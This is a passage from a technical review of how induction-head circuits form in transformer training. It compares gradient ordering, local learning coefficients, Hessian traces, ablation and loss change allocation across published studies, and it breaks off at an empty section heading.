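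The 2026 paper also tested a model with three layers and one head per layer. In this model, an induction circuit can form in layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. All three circuits solve the task, and which one formed depended on the random starting weights. A model retrained with another seed can therefore learn the same ability in different layers.

The circuit with the largest starting weights didn't always win. Musat and colleagues varied the starting values of two weights, the one with which layer 2 matches layer 1's output and the corresponding one between layers 3 and 2. When the second was large, the circuit in layers 2 and 3 tended to win, as expected. But the circuit in layers 1 and 3 seemed more likely to win when the first weight was large, even though it doesn't use that weight. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to win only when both were large, although it uses only the first.

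The researchers attribute this to interactions between the circuits. The circuits in layers 1–2 and 1–3 share a previous-token head in layer 1, so they can help each other. The circuit in layers 2–3 uses layer 2 for a different purpose and competes with them. A large second weight might therefore help the circuit in layers 1–2 by holding back the one in layers 1–3. This is a plausible reading of the training curves, but the researchers don't prove it.

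The competition makes early gradients harder to interpret. A head could receive a strong gradient as part of a circuit that later loses. Averaging each layer's gradients over several seeds would also mix runs in which the layer had different roles. It would be better to identify the winning heads in each run first, then average the gradients by role.

### Why the studies largely agree on the order

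| Work | Task | Starting weights | Training | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bietti and colleagues, proof | Triggers with new partners in each text | Zero | One matrix at a time | Output, second-layer keys, first-layer keys |
| Bietti and colleagues, experiments | The same, with Shakespeare's character pairs | Random | Together, or with some matrices frozen at first | Output first, then usually second-layer keys |
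| Muşat and colleagues | Item-label pairs | Zero | Together | Output, second layer, first layer |
| Musat and colleagues, 2026 | Pairs, some of which the model can memorize | Random | Together | Memorized pairs, then the induction circuit |

*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) also used staged training from zero, with queries and keys merged. As Muşat and colleagues describe it, a two-layer transformer learned to use the context to continue Markov chains, which are sequences where each token depends only on the one before. Staged training gives weaker evidence about order than joint training, because the researchers decide when each matrix trains.

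The agreement between the proofs and the experiments is still encouraging, since the experiments used random weights and often trained all the matrices together. But in all the tasks, a previous-token head is of little use outside the induction circuit. In ordinary language, knowing the previous token directly helps predict the next one, so such a head could develop early for reasons unrelated to the circuit.

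The order would change if the first layer in the 16-pair example already had $\alpha=3.8$, about its value when the loss has halved. The correct label would then give 60% of its attention to its item instead of 3%, and the slope for $\beta$ would initially be about 19 times larger for the same $\gamma$. The loss would halve in well under 100 units of time instead of 630. The first layer would have learned before the others, and most of the plateau would be gone.

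These derivations use plain gradient descent, in which a matrix with a small gradient moves slowly. Adam enlarges small gradients that keep the same sign, so it could shorten the wait between one matrix starting to learn and the next. Muşat and colleagues trained an ordinary two-layer attention model with AdamW. It learned the same circuit within 300 steps, but they didn't report the order in which the circuit's parts formed.

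### What the gradient norm of each matrix should show

If the theory applies to a small language model, the gradient of the future induction head's output weights should pulse while in-context loss is still nearly flat. The gradient of that head's query-key weights should grow next, and then the gradient of the previous-token head's query-key weights. All three gradients should then rise sharply together as the loss falls. In the 16-pair example, the three numbers scale matrices of equal size, so their gradient norms would have the same ratios as the slopes in the table.

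A researcher looking for the earliest gradient would therefore choose the output weights of the later layer, while one looking for the largest gradient during the fall in loss would choose the first layer's attention weights. Both choices are valid, but neither includes the whole circuit.

The early pulse is weaker evidence of an induction circuit. An untrained head's average of the context helps predict many kinds of text, so the output weights of other heads should also have early gradients, even in a one-layer model that never forms an induction circuit. The growth in the query-key gradients is more specific but harder to measure. At time 260 in the example, the second-layer slope is 27 times smaller than the output slope was at the start. Sampling noise could easily hide a slope that small, so the estimate from two independent minibatches is especially useful.

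Varying the context length is a better test than checking the order alone. Halving the number of pairs should make the output pulse end about twice as early and the steep fall come about four times as early. A change in the learning-rate schedule would be unlikely to produce both ratios. If both appear, researchers could then clamp one part of the circuit during training to test whether each gradient depends on the parts before it.

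## Head-by-head measurements while induction heads form

The order of learning in the previous section comes from artificial tasks. The most direct measurements on ordinary text are in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024, not the team that ranked kinds of parameters by sharpness). Wang and Hoogland's team followed all 16 heads of a small transformer through training, mainly with a statistic that doesn't use the Hessian, then measured the same heads with Hessian traces and ablation.

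### Five stages in a two-layer model

The model comes from Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. It has two layers of eight heads, no MLPs and about 3 million parameters. They trained it on part of the Pile, a public collection of text, for 50,000 steps of about 100,000 tokens each, and divided the run into five stages:

| Stage | Steps | What the model learns | Change in loss | Change in local learning coefficient |
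|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Bigrams (which token tends to follow which) | −2.33 | +26.4 |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Multigrams (longer common sequences, sometimes with gaps) | −1.22 | +22.5 |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads | −0.18 | −1.57 |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads | −0.40 | +8.62 |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | Little that is new, as the model converges | −0.34 | +1.77 |

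The induction circuit therefore forms between about 0.7 and 1.7 billion tokens, a little earlier than in the small models of Olsson and colleagues. Its formation is barely visible in the loss at this resolution. The loss falls by an average of 0.22 per 1,000 steps in LM2, 0.09 in LM3 and 0.05 in LM4, which looks like an ordinary slowdown in learning.

Hoogland and colleagues placed the stage boundaries at turning points of the coefficient in the last column, measured for the whole network. The coefficient therefore can't also serve as evidence that the boundaries reflect changes in the model. That evidence comes from tests of the model's behaviour and of individual heads, whose results changed in most of the same periods. If a Hessian statistic shows no change at a boundary, it disagrees with the coefficient, but the model may not have changed there.

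### What the coefficient measures

The local learning coefficient describes how quickly the set of good weights shrinks as the standard for "good" gets stricter. Let $V(t)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $t$ of the loss at the current weights. Then

$$\lambda = -\lim_{t\to0}\log_2\frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)} .$$

For the refined version, Wang and colleagues let only one component's weights vary, and they can compute the loss on any text they choose.

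A single weight $x$ shows how the coefficient differs from curvature. If the loss is $x^2$, halving the loss tolerance $t$ shrinks the permitted range of $x$ by a factor of $\sqrt2$, so the coefficient is ½. A loss of $100x^2$ also gives ½, although its curvature is 100 times larger. A loss of $x^4$ gives ¼ and a weight with no effect on the loss gives 0, although the second derivative at $x=0$ is zero in both cases. Multiplying a head's query weights by 10 also leaves the exact coefficient unchanged, because it multiplies the permitted volumes at $t$ and $t/2$ by the same factor.

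Nobody can compute these volumes directly for a head with 32,768 weights, so Wang and colleagues estimate the coefficient by sampling:

1. Start from the checkpoint and hold every weight outside the head fixed.
2. Move the head's weights by small gradient steps, adding random noise and a pull back toward the starting point. This procedure is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics.
3. Average the loss over the samples, subtract the loss at the starting point and multiply by a constant.

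With $v^*$ for the head's weights at the checkpoint and $\ell$ for the loss, the estimate and the distribution of the samples are

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell(v)]-\ell(v^*)\big), \qquad p(v)\propto \exp\!\Big(-n\beta\,\ell(v)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert v-v^*\rVert^2\Big).$$

Wang and colleagues set $n\beta$ to 30, so an average rise in loss of 0.1 gives a coefficient of 3. They set the strength of the pull, $\gamma$, to 200 and drew 200 samples in each of four independent chains.

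These settings bring the estimate closer to the Hessian than the definition suggests. If the loss is quadratic and the sampling is exact, a direction with curvature $h$ adds

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{30h}{30h+200}$$

to the estimate. A curvature of 1 adds 0.065, a curvature of 100 adds 0.47, and a curvature of 5,000, about the largest eigenvalue that Wang and colleagues saw in this model, adds 0.50. The estimate therefore behaves like a trace with a ceiling on each direction. A few very sharp directions can dominate the Hessian trace but not the coefficient. The formula also contains the raw curvature $h$, so the estimate is not fully protected against rescaling, even though the exact coefficient is.

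### Checkpoints that are not minima

The theory assumes that the weights are at a local minimum of the loss. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation, because checkpoints taken during training are unlikely to be minima.

The size of the problem depends on the gradient. If the loss is roughly linear over the sampled distance, the sampler drifts downhill, which lowers the estimate by

$$\frac{(n\beta)^2}{\gamma}\lVert g\rVert^2 = 4.5\,\lVert g\rVert^2 ,$$

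where $g$ is the head's gradient. A gradient norm of 0.1 lowers it by 0.045, which hardly matters, but a norm of 1 lowers it by 4.5. Negative curvature lowers it too. So the estimate is least trustworthy when a head is learning fastest, and a dip during a transition might come from the gradient instead of a simpler solution.

Wang and colleagues can't check their estimates against the true values, which are unknown for a transformer, and they trust the order of the heads more than the numbers. The results also depend on the sampling settings. On several texts, the LM3 decline ran from about step 5,500 to 8,000 instead of 6,500 to 8,500, and they suspect that raising $n\beta$ from 23 to 30 caused the shift.

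### How the heads' curves separate

Wang and colleagues labelled each head by what it does at the end of training. The first layer has two previous-token heads, a current-token head that attends to its own position, and five multigram heads. The second layer has two induction heads and six multigram heads.

All the curves look similar early on, but they then diverge, and heads of the same type end up with curves of similar shape and size. In the second layer, the induction heads end with low values and the multigram heads with higher ones. The multigram heads that have memorized more sequences tend to end with the highest values.

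Four clustering methods, given only the curves, all separated the two induction heads from the other six heads in their layer. Picking two of the eight heads at random would select the induction heads once in 28 tries. The methods grouped the first-layer heads less cleanly, putting one multigram head with the previous-token and current-token heads when they had to form two groups.

This sorts the heads only after training, because the methods used the curves for the whole of training. Wang and colleagues say they couldn't have grouped the heads confidently without the full curves. They also chose the number of groups by eye, because the standard measures of clustering quality worked poorly on eight curves.

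The evidence on timing is better. Wang and colleagues measured the two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, on code from GitHub because code often repeats itself. The coefficient for 1:7 peaked several thousand steps before the one for 1:6. To check this, they ablated one head at a time and tracked the in-context learning score. In both cases, the improvement in the score coincided with the peak for the remaining head. When they let both heads' weights vary together, the coefficient peaked at the end of the model's overall improvement in in-context learning.

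The single transition seen in the whole model was two heads forming at different times, and a general-purpose measure of each head's weights showed when each one formed. This is the paper's most encouraging result for localization, but it relies on text chosen because induction helps predict it. The measure also peaks at the end of the change, which is too late for early warning.

During LM4, the multigram heads in the first layer also started to feed those in the second, forming a separate circuit that helps close nested brackets. Wang and colleagues traced this partly with composition scores, which measure how strongly a later head reads from an earlier head's output. The current-token head's scores with the second-layer multigram heads also rose sharply towards the end of LM4, then fell.

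### Hessian traces of the same heads

Wang and colleagues also estimated the Hessian trace of each head with Hutchinson's method, using 100 samples of text and 50 random vectors. For the whole model, the trace marked the start of LM2 and LM4 but not LM3. It kept rising after LM4, when the coefficient had almost levelled off.

The traces of single heads distinguished some head types. In the first layer, the traces of the previous-token heads stayed level until their composition scores with the induction heads peaked. The multigram heads shared an earlier peak, and the current-token head differed only in the size of its trace. In the second layer, 1:7 peaked later than the other heads, but the trace of 1:6 resembled that of a multigram head. It had two peaks, and Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the second was real or noise. On code, where the coefficient had been most useful, the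 traces were too noisy to interpret.

They tried two other curvature statistics, but only on the whole model. The trace of the Fisher information matrix, which uses text generated by the model itself, had much the same shape as the Hessian trace but was noisier. The approximate rank of the Hessian, a count of eigenvalues above a threshold, depended so much on how they set the threshold that they call the result inconclusive.

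| Measure | Applied to | Separates types of head | Marks stage boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined local learning coefficient | Heads and whole model | Yes, most clearly in the second layer | Yes, but the whole-model version defines them |
| Hessian trace | Heads and whole model | Partly; one induction head resembles multigram heads | Start of LM2 and LM4, not of LM3 |
| Fisher trace | Whole model | Not measured | Similar to the Hessian trace, with more noise |
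| Hessian rank | Whole model | Not measured | No |
| Ablation | Heads | Mostly; one induction head is less distinct | Several heads rise in LM4 |

Hoogland and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a smaller transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its context. Hessian statistics for that model also didn't show the clear boundaries that the coefficient did.

In the language model, the trace and the coefficient tended to rise and fall together in stages LM1, LM2 and LM5, but did so less reliably in LM3 and LM4, when the induction circuit formed. This is only weak evidence against using curvature to detect the circuit forming, because the traces cover whole heads, which could hide the predicted rise and fall of query-key curvature, and were not corrected for the scale of the weights.

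### Ablation through training

To compare the coefficient with ablation, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with zeros, with its average, or with its output on a different text, and recorded the rise in loss. The third method separated the types best, though not by much. All three take less computation than estimating the coefficient.

Removing head 1:7 began to have an effect in LM4, as expected. The ablation scores of the previous-token heads also rose in LM4, one stage after those heads are thought to form. This makes sense if information about the previous token becomes much more useful once an induction head can use it. It also means that ablation shows when a head becomes useful, which can be later than when it forms.

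The order of the stages contradicts the gradient order predicted from the toy tasks, probably because previous-token attention is useful by itself on ordinary text. Wang and colleagues found that both previous-token heads initially predicted simple multigrams.

### Four training runs

Wang and colleagues trained the same architecture with three more random seeds. Two of the four runs developed two previous-token heads and two induction heads, and the other two developed one of each. The induction heads were heads 6 and 7 in the original run, and head 0, head 6, and heads 1 and 3 in the three new runs, respectively, so the signal followed a head's role rather than its number.

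Clusters fitted to the first run mostly carried over to the others. One previous-token head was labelled as a current-token head, and in another run the current-token head didn't stand out. The whole-model stages were less stable, and some runs had no LM3. But the multigram heads' coefficients began to fall after LM2 in every run, which is a good reason to measure heads separately. The seed comparison covers the coefficient but not the Hessian trace, so we don't know how well the trace results repeat.

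### Negative curvature in a line-break model

Traces can also miss negative curvature, which provided the path off the plateau in the toy examples. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (ICML 2026), Chaudhari found negative curvature in a different transition. The task was to predict line breaks in artificial fixed-width text, which requires counting the characters in the current line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, represents this count as a position along a curve in its activation space.

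Chaudhari's small transformer abruptly formed such a curve and began to break lines accurately. Early in training, removing the part of the activations that holds the count had no effect. As the curve formed, the same removal raised the loss more and more. During the transition, the changes to the attention weights were low-rank, meaning they used only a few directions, and the loss had a direction of negative curvature that later disappeared. Chaudhari reads this as escape from a saddle, a flat region with a downhill way out.

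Starting from smaller weights delayed the transition, as it does in the two-weight example. Under gradient descent with small steps, the loss in that example reaches the middle of its fall after about 2.0 units of time when the weights start at $a=b=0.1$, and after about 4.3 when they start at $a=b=0.01$.

This is the best match so far between a real training run and the picture from toy models, though the task isn't induction. A direction of negative curvature also makes it easier to tell when a transition happens than where in the network it happens. To locate the transition, a researcher would need to know how much of that direction lies in each head.

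### Activation spectra without curvature

A head's outputs can be measured without any derivatives. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, fed models 2,000 sequences of random tokens in which one token appears a second time, collected each head's output at the repeated token, and stacked these vectors into a matrix. With $\sigma_i$ for the matrix's singular values, Xu's participation ratio is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}.$$

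The measure is 1 if a head's output always lies along the same direction and 10 if the output spreads evenly over ten directions. Xu sums the excess over 1 across checkpoints to favour heads whose output keeps depending on the text.

The measure did well on a 51-million-parameter model that learned to recall a code word from earlier in the text. In one run, four of the 128 heads stood out at about step 800, just as the ability appeared. Removing those four at step 4,000 cut accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while removing four random heads from the same layer had no effect. Xu reports that the measure found the right heads in all six training runs, though these differed each time.

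In models with about a billion parameters, the heads that the ratio ranks highest are general-purpose ones in the first two layers. Xu says that the ratio alone can't distinguish an induction head from a previous-token head, so a second step has to test where each head attends.

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, applied the method to about ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B and two other models. In every induction head sampled, the ratio was elevated at or before the first checkpoint where the head passed the attention test. The checkpoints are too far apart to establish that the ratio gives early warning. Two neighbouring Pythia 1B checkpoints are at 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, so the whole window that Olsson and colleagues described could fit between them. For OLMoE, the induction circuit was already present at the first available checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens.

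Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, examined 22 checkpoints of each of two smaller Pythia models and found no early warning in the weights. Li's statistic measures how far a head's query-key product rotates vectors instead of stretching them. It is computed from the product's eigenvalues and is unaffected by rescaling. Every head starts near the value for random weights, about 0.61. In the finished Pythia models, the strongest previous-token heads are still near that value, while the median head has fallen to between 0.40 and 0.45. Li dates this decline to after the circuit formed. A search for the heads that changed most would therefore miss the strongest previous-token heads.

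Composition scores did better at pairing heads across layers. For each of three induction heads in GPT-2 and three in Pythia 410M, Li ranked all earlier heads by how strongly the induction head's query-key weights read from them. The known previous-token head came first every time, out of as many as 176 candidates. The method requires already knowing which head is the induction head, and Li applied it to fully trained models.

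### Heads that change jobs

Most of these studies label heads at the end of training, which can be misleading. Xu screened every head again at each checkpoint and found that the early and final induction circuits shared only about a third of their combined members, although the early circuit contained about two thirds of the final one. Both can be true if the early circuit is larger. For example, with ten early heads, six final heads and four in both, the shared heads are two thirds of the final circuit but one third of the twelve distinct heads.

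Some of the heads that dropped out became attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token, and removing them no longer affected induction. Others began attending to earlier copies of the current token and still mattered. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that many heads that end up encoding which task a prompt's examples illustrate first had high induction scores that later declined. It found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. A gradient pulse in such a head could correctly mark an induction head forming but be counted as a false alarm when compared with the final labels.

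### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tracked the gradient norm or the Hessian eigenvalues of each head at closely spaced checkpoints while induction heads formed. The traces of Wang and colleagues come closest. Petrov and colleagues compared Hessian blocks only before and after training on images. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) approximates curvature separately for value and output weights, because value weights receive individual tokens and output weights receive mixtures of them. However, it uses the result to attribute a head's behaviour to training examples.

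The two-layer model of Hoogland and colleagues would suit the experiment, since its stages and head types are already known. A researcher could save it every 50 steps from step 5,000 to step 20,000, which gives about 300 checkpoints, and measure the following on both ordinary text and repeated random tokens:

- **Gradients:** the norm for each head's query, key, value and output weights, estimated from two independent minibatches and multiplied by the weight norm.
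- **Curvature within heads:** the largest and smallest eigenvalues of each head's query-key block and value-output block, multiplied by the squared weight norm after the paired matrices have been rescaled to equal norms.
- **Curvature between heads:** one entry for each of the 120 pairs of heads, as in Wolinski's table.
- **Roles:** each head's prefix-matching and previous-token scores at every checkpoint, so that heads which later change jobs still count.

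The second item requires 384,000 Hessian-vector products on each kind of text, at 20 per eigenvalue. At the original batch size, that is roughly 15 times the computation of the training run, which is feasible for a model this small. A one-layer model trained on the same schedule would serve as a control.

The researcher would fix the statistic on one run, then use it to pick one head in each layer of new runs. In a run with one previous-token head and one induction head, random guessing would identify both correctly once in 64 tries. Identifying both correctly in two such runs would happen by chance about once in 4,000 tries.

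## Assigning the fall in loss to layers and heads

Gradient norms and curvature describe the loss around a single checkpoint. To find out which heads produced a fall in loss, a researcher also needs to know how their weights changed. Loss change allocation combines the gradients with these weight changes. *LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method for small image networks, and other researchers later applied it to transformers.

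### Gradient times movement

Over one training step, the change in loss is approximately the sum of each weight's slope times its movement:

$$L(\theta_{t+1})-L(\theta_t)\approx\sum_i g_i(\theta_t)\,\big(\theta_{t+1,i}-\theta_{t,i}\big).$$

Each term is one weight's allocation for that step. A negative allocation means that the weight's movement lowered the loss, and a positive one means that it raised the loss. Over a whole training run, the division is exact if the slope is the current one at every point of the path:

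$$L(\theta_T)-L(\theta_0)=\sum_i\int g_i\,d\theta_i .$$

Allocations have the same units as the loss, so a researcher can add them up by head, by layer or over a stretch of training. Lan and colleagues compute the gradients of the loss on the whole training set, but the optimizer uses minibatches, so a weight can easily move in a direction that raises the loss on the whole set.

Suppose the two-weight network has reached $a=1$ and $b=0.5$. The product is too small, so raising either weight would lower the loss. But momentum, the part of each update carried over from earlier steps, lowers $a$ to 0.9 while $b$ rises to 0.6.

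| | $a$ | $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at the start of the step | −0.25 | −0.50 | |
| Movement | −0.10 | +0.10 | |
| Slope × movement | +0.025 | −0.050 | −0.025 |
| Allocation with slopes averaged over the step | +0.026 | −0.045 | −0.019 |

The loss falls by 0.019, from 0.125 to 0.106. The movement of $b$ lowers it by more than 0.019, and the movement of $a$ cancels part of that reduction.

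The gradient norm can't show this. It is 0.56 at the start of the step whichever way the weights then move. If $a$ had risen by 0.1 as well, the first-order estimate of the fall would have been three times as large, 0.075 instead of 0.025. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) splits the first-order change for whole language models into three factors, and the same split works for a block:

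$$g_b^\top\Delta\theta_b=\lVert g_b\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\theta_b\rVert\cos\phi_b ,$$

where $\phi_b$ is the angle between the block's gradient and its movement. A head with a large gradient gets no credit if its weights don't move, or if they move at right angles to the gradient. For plain gradient descent on the full data, the movement is always directly downhill and proportional to the gradient, so the squared gradient norm already gives the allocation for small steps. The two measures come apart because of minibatch noise, momentum and Adam.

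Allocations are also fairly robust to rescaling. If a head's query weights were 10 times larger along the whole path and its key weights 10 times smaller, the slopes and movements would change by opposite factors and every allocation would stay the same. A gradual drift in scale does affect the allocations. If the queries grow by 1% and the keys shrink by 1%, the loss barely changes, but the two matrices get equal and opposite allocations, so it is safer to add the query and key allocations before interpreting them.

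### Keeping the total accurate

Slopes change during a step, so the first-order formula can be badly wrong. Lan and colleagues replaced the starting slope with an average over the step, known as Simpson's rule:

$$\tfrac16\Big(g(\theta_t)+4\,g\big(\tfrac{\theta_t+\theta_{t+1}}{2}\big)+g(\theta_{t+1})\Big).$$

This produced the last row of the table above. If the sum still differed from the actual change in loss by 0.001 or more, they divided the step into smaller pieces. They also kept the accumulated error over each run below 1%.

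For ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, the first-order formula overstated the total fall in loss by about 1,190% with SGD, while Simpson's rule was off by 0.03%. First-order estimates of the fall were consistently too large because the loss mostly curves upward along the path, so the downhill slope gets shallower as the weights move.

The method requires computing the gradient over the whole training set at least twice per step. For ResNet-20, this took 18 to 20 seconds per step on one GPU, or about 26 hours for a run of only 5,000 steps.

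### Layers that moved against the gradient

Lan and colleagues trained four networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). At any given step, only 50% to 58% of the weights with any effect lowered the loss, fewer than they had expected. Over the course of training, most weights lowered the loss in about half of the steps and raised it in the other half.

Much of the change in loss assigned to individual weights comes from oscillation. In ResNet-20 trained with SGD, a weight reversed direction every 6.7 steps on average. A weight swinging across a valley in the loss lowers the loss on the way down and raises it on the way up the other side. Counting the weights that lower the loss is therefore a poor way to locate learning. The sum over a layer is more informative because the swings cancel, leaving the small imbalance between them.

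Those sums showed that in the paper's ten runs of ResNet-20 with SGD, the first and last layers consistently raised the loss over training as a whole, while every other layer lowered it. Minibatch noise can't easily explain this. A minibatch gradient equals the full gradient on average, so noise alone shouldn't make a layer raise the loss on average.

The researchers suggested that the last layer lags slightly behind the others. Suppose the last layer climbs one side of its valley, raising the loss, and the other layers then move in a way that flattens that side. When the last layer moves back down, it lowers the loss by less than it had raised it.

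To test this, they varied the age of the gradients used to update the last layer. With a momentum of $n/(n+1)$, these gradients are on average $n$ steps old, so a momentum of 0.9 gives a delay of nine steps. They trained the last layer with delays from 9 down to 0 and kept the other layers at 9. As the delay fell, the last layer's total changed almost linearly, from raising the loss to lowering it a lot. Its neighbours did worse as it improved, and eventually they raised the loss instead.

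This is good evidence that relative timing affects how the credit is divided, but less direct evidence that the last layer lags in an ordinary run, where all the layers have the same momentum. Lower momentum usually also means smaller effective steps, which could have caused the large contribution at short delays. But when the researchers cut the last layer's learning rate tenfold, its allocation was near zero, much as it was when they froze the layer, so smaller steps alone don't seem to explain the large contribution.

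Freezing a layer that raises the loss sometimes improves training and sometimes doesn't. Freezing the last layer of ResNet-20 at its random starting values improved the final training loss. Freezing the first layer brought no improvement, because the layers next to it then contributed less. In AllCNN, another image network, the last layer also raised the loss, yet freezing it made the final loss worse. But every layer lowered the loss in the two simpler MNIST networks, and in AllCNN when it was trained with Adam.

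In the paper's three-layer MNIST network, 12 of the 20 steps with the largest local peaks in learning were the same in all three layers, far more than chance would produce. A shared peak therefore doesn't establish that two layers form a circuit together.

### Transformers, module by module

A language model's training set is too large to compute a full gradient at every step. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation*, instead drew a fresh minibatch after each update and averaged the results over 15 updates. The minibatch must be fresh because an update looks better than it was when measured on the batch that produced it. The method only doubled the training time.

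As a check, they compared it with full gradients on 10,000 sentences. The two rankings of the model's 15 modules agreed well, with a Kendall correlation of 0.905, or disagreement about 5 of the 105 possible pairs. However, the paper's formula uses only the slope at the start of each step, so the comparison doesn't test for the error that Lan and colleagues corrected.

Zhu and colleagues trained translation transformers, which have an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation. In the encoder, the first and last layers contributed most to the fall in loss. In the decoder, contributions rose with depth. The word embeddings and the output layer contributed little, and most of the embeddings' contribution came from frequent words.

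The researchers divided each module's total by its number of weights. As with average sharpness, a large embedding matrix can therefore score low and still account for much of the fall in loss.

Vázquez, Celikkanat and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Parameter Contributions*, used totals instead. They trained 12-layer transformers on three tasks, including ordinary next-token prediction, and computed a separate allocation for each weight matrix. The MLP matrices contributed most in all three. Each has four times as many weights as an attention matrix, but that explains only part of the gap they report. In the next-token model, attention contributed most in layer 1 and in layers 6 to 10, while the MLP contributions grew towards the last layer.

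No whole layer raised the loss in any of their models. The lagging layers of ResNet-20 may therefore be specific to certain image networks and training settings.

Vázquez and colleagues plot totals in the millions, far more than the loss per token could fall. Guessing uniformly among 32,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.4 nats, so a model can't improve by much more than that per token. They may have summed the loss over all the tokens in a batch, and integration error may have added to it. Comparing the total with the actual fall in loss would show how much is error. Until then, the results are better evidence about which components contribute more than about how much each contributes.

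### Directions instead of weights

A layer's total can hide a transition if different examples improve at different times. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) therefore modified the method to compute allocations for each predicted token separately and to divide the change in loss among directions in weight space instead of single weights.

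They built the set of directions, or basis, from saved checkpoints:

1. At the first checkpoint, find the top eigenvector of the Hessian.
2. At each later checkpoint, remove the directions already in the basis and add the top eigenvector of what remains.
3. Afterwards, discard any direction along which the average loss rose over training, since the sharpest directions often reflect oscillation.

If $b$ is one of these directions, with length 1, the allocation for token $x$ over an interval is

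$$(b^\top g_x)(b^\top\Delta\theta)+\tfrac12\,\lambda_{x,b}\,(b^\top\Delta\theta)^2 .$$

$g_x$ is the gradient of that token's loss, and $\lambda_{x,b}$ is the curvature of its loss along $b$, estimated from how the gradient changes. The second term is included because the directions are chosen for their high curvature, though in practice it made little difference. Adding up the allocations over time gives each token a separate loss curve for every direction, and a clustering algorithm then groups tokens with similar curves.

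Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried this with 50 directions on a three-layer transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some output digits require carrying a 1 from the previous column. If the method works, it should put those digits in the same cluster without labels. They also counted "hidden breakthroughs", clusters whose sharpest bend comes after step 1,000, when the average loss is already flat.

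| What they clustered | Highest share of carries in any cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss of each token | 51% | 0% |
| Allocation to 50 single weights | 79% | 1.9% |
| Squared gradient along the Hessian directions | 66% | 28.4% |
| Allocation along random directions | 90% | 3.1% |
| Allocation along the Hessian directions | 97% | 35.5% |

The comparison with squared gradients directly supports including movement. The squared-gradient method uses the same directions but leaves out how far the weights moved along them, and its best cluster is much less pure. Random directions isolated carrying almost as well as the Hessian directions did, so curvature isn't essential for that, but it did matter for finding late breakthroughs.

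The count of hidden breakthroughs should be read with some caution, because the definition sets no minimum size for a breakthrough. Every curve has a sharpest bend, however slight, and 90% of the 10,000 training steps come after step 1,000. As printed, the formula also picks the point where a falling loss levels off rather than where the fall begins. The low figure for random directions suggests that noise alone doesn't produce the result, but sharp directions oscillate more than random ones, so the control is imperfect.

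The team then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. They kept 26 of 30 directions, and 22 of those had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. In one cluster, the next word is "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. The loss along that cluster's direction changed suddenly, while the ordinary loss on the same tokens fell smoothly. The team compared their directions with random ones only for the arithmetic model, so we don't know how many such clusters random directions would yield in English.

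These directions are better at separating abilities than at showing where in the model they arise. An eigenvector of the full Hessian usually has nonzero entries in every layer, so a breakthrough along it identifies a group of tokens that improved together but not the head responsible. Kangaslahti and colleagues mention locating breakthroughs in the weights as one purpose of the method, but their experiments don't divide any direction among layers or heads. A researcher could divide a direction by computing the squared length of its component in each head, but this measure has the same weaknesses as a head's share of the top eigenvector.

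### Credit for parts that work together

A direction that crosses layers has an advantage when two parts of the network depend on each other. In the two-weight network, a single direction that raises $a$ and $b$ equally accounts for the entire fall in loss. Dividing the fall between $a$ and $b$ is harder, because each weight's share depends on the path between the endpoints, even though the total does not.

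Take the full transition, from $a=b=0.1$ to $a=b=1$, during which the loss falls by 0.49:

| Order of movement | Credit to $a$ | Credit to $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ first, then $b$ | 17% | 83% |
| Both together | 50% | 50% |
| $b$ first, then $a$ | 83% | 17% |

Whichever weight moves last gets most of the credit, because the loss falls steeply with it only once the other weight is large. Yet the finished network is the same in all three cases. Changing one weight alone would lower the loss by 0.085, and the remaining 0.32 requires changing both. No division of that 0.32 is more correct than another, even when the integral is accurate.

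The fall in loss is easier to divide among heads that do the same job in parallel. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* found that the loss fell steadily as more of the second-layer induction heads were active, so it makes some sense to give each of them a share of the fall. A previous-token head and an induction head are more like $a$ and $b$.

Under gradient descent with small steps, each layer's credit for the fall in loss is proportional to its squared slope. In the 16-pair example based on Muşat and colleagues, when the loss has halved, the output layer gets about 11% of the credit, the second layer 32%, and the first layer, which was the last to start learning, 57%.

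Ordinary text could reverse this. In the two-layer language model of Hoogland and colleagues, the previous-token heads formed before the induction heads, so the induction heads would probably receive the larger share of the fall in loss over the later stage. The same kind of circuit could therefore appear to be in different layers, depending on which part developed first.

Using sparse checkpoints makes the problem harder to see but doesn't solve it. A researcher who has only the start and end of a transition can integrate along the straight line between them and get the correct total. But in the two-weight example, the straight line gives each weight half the credit even if $a$ finished moving before $b$ began.

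### Allocation while induction heads form

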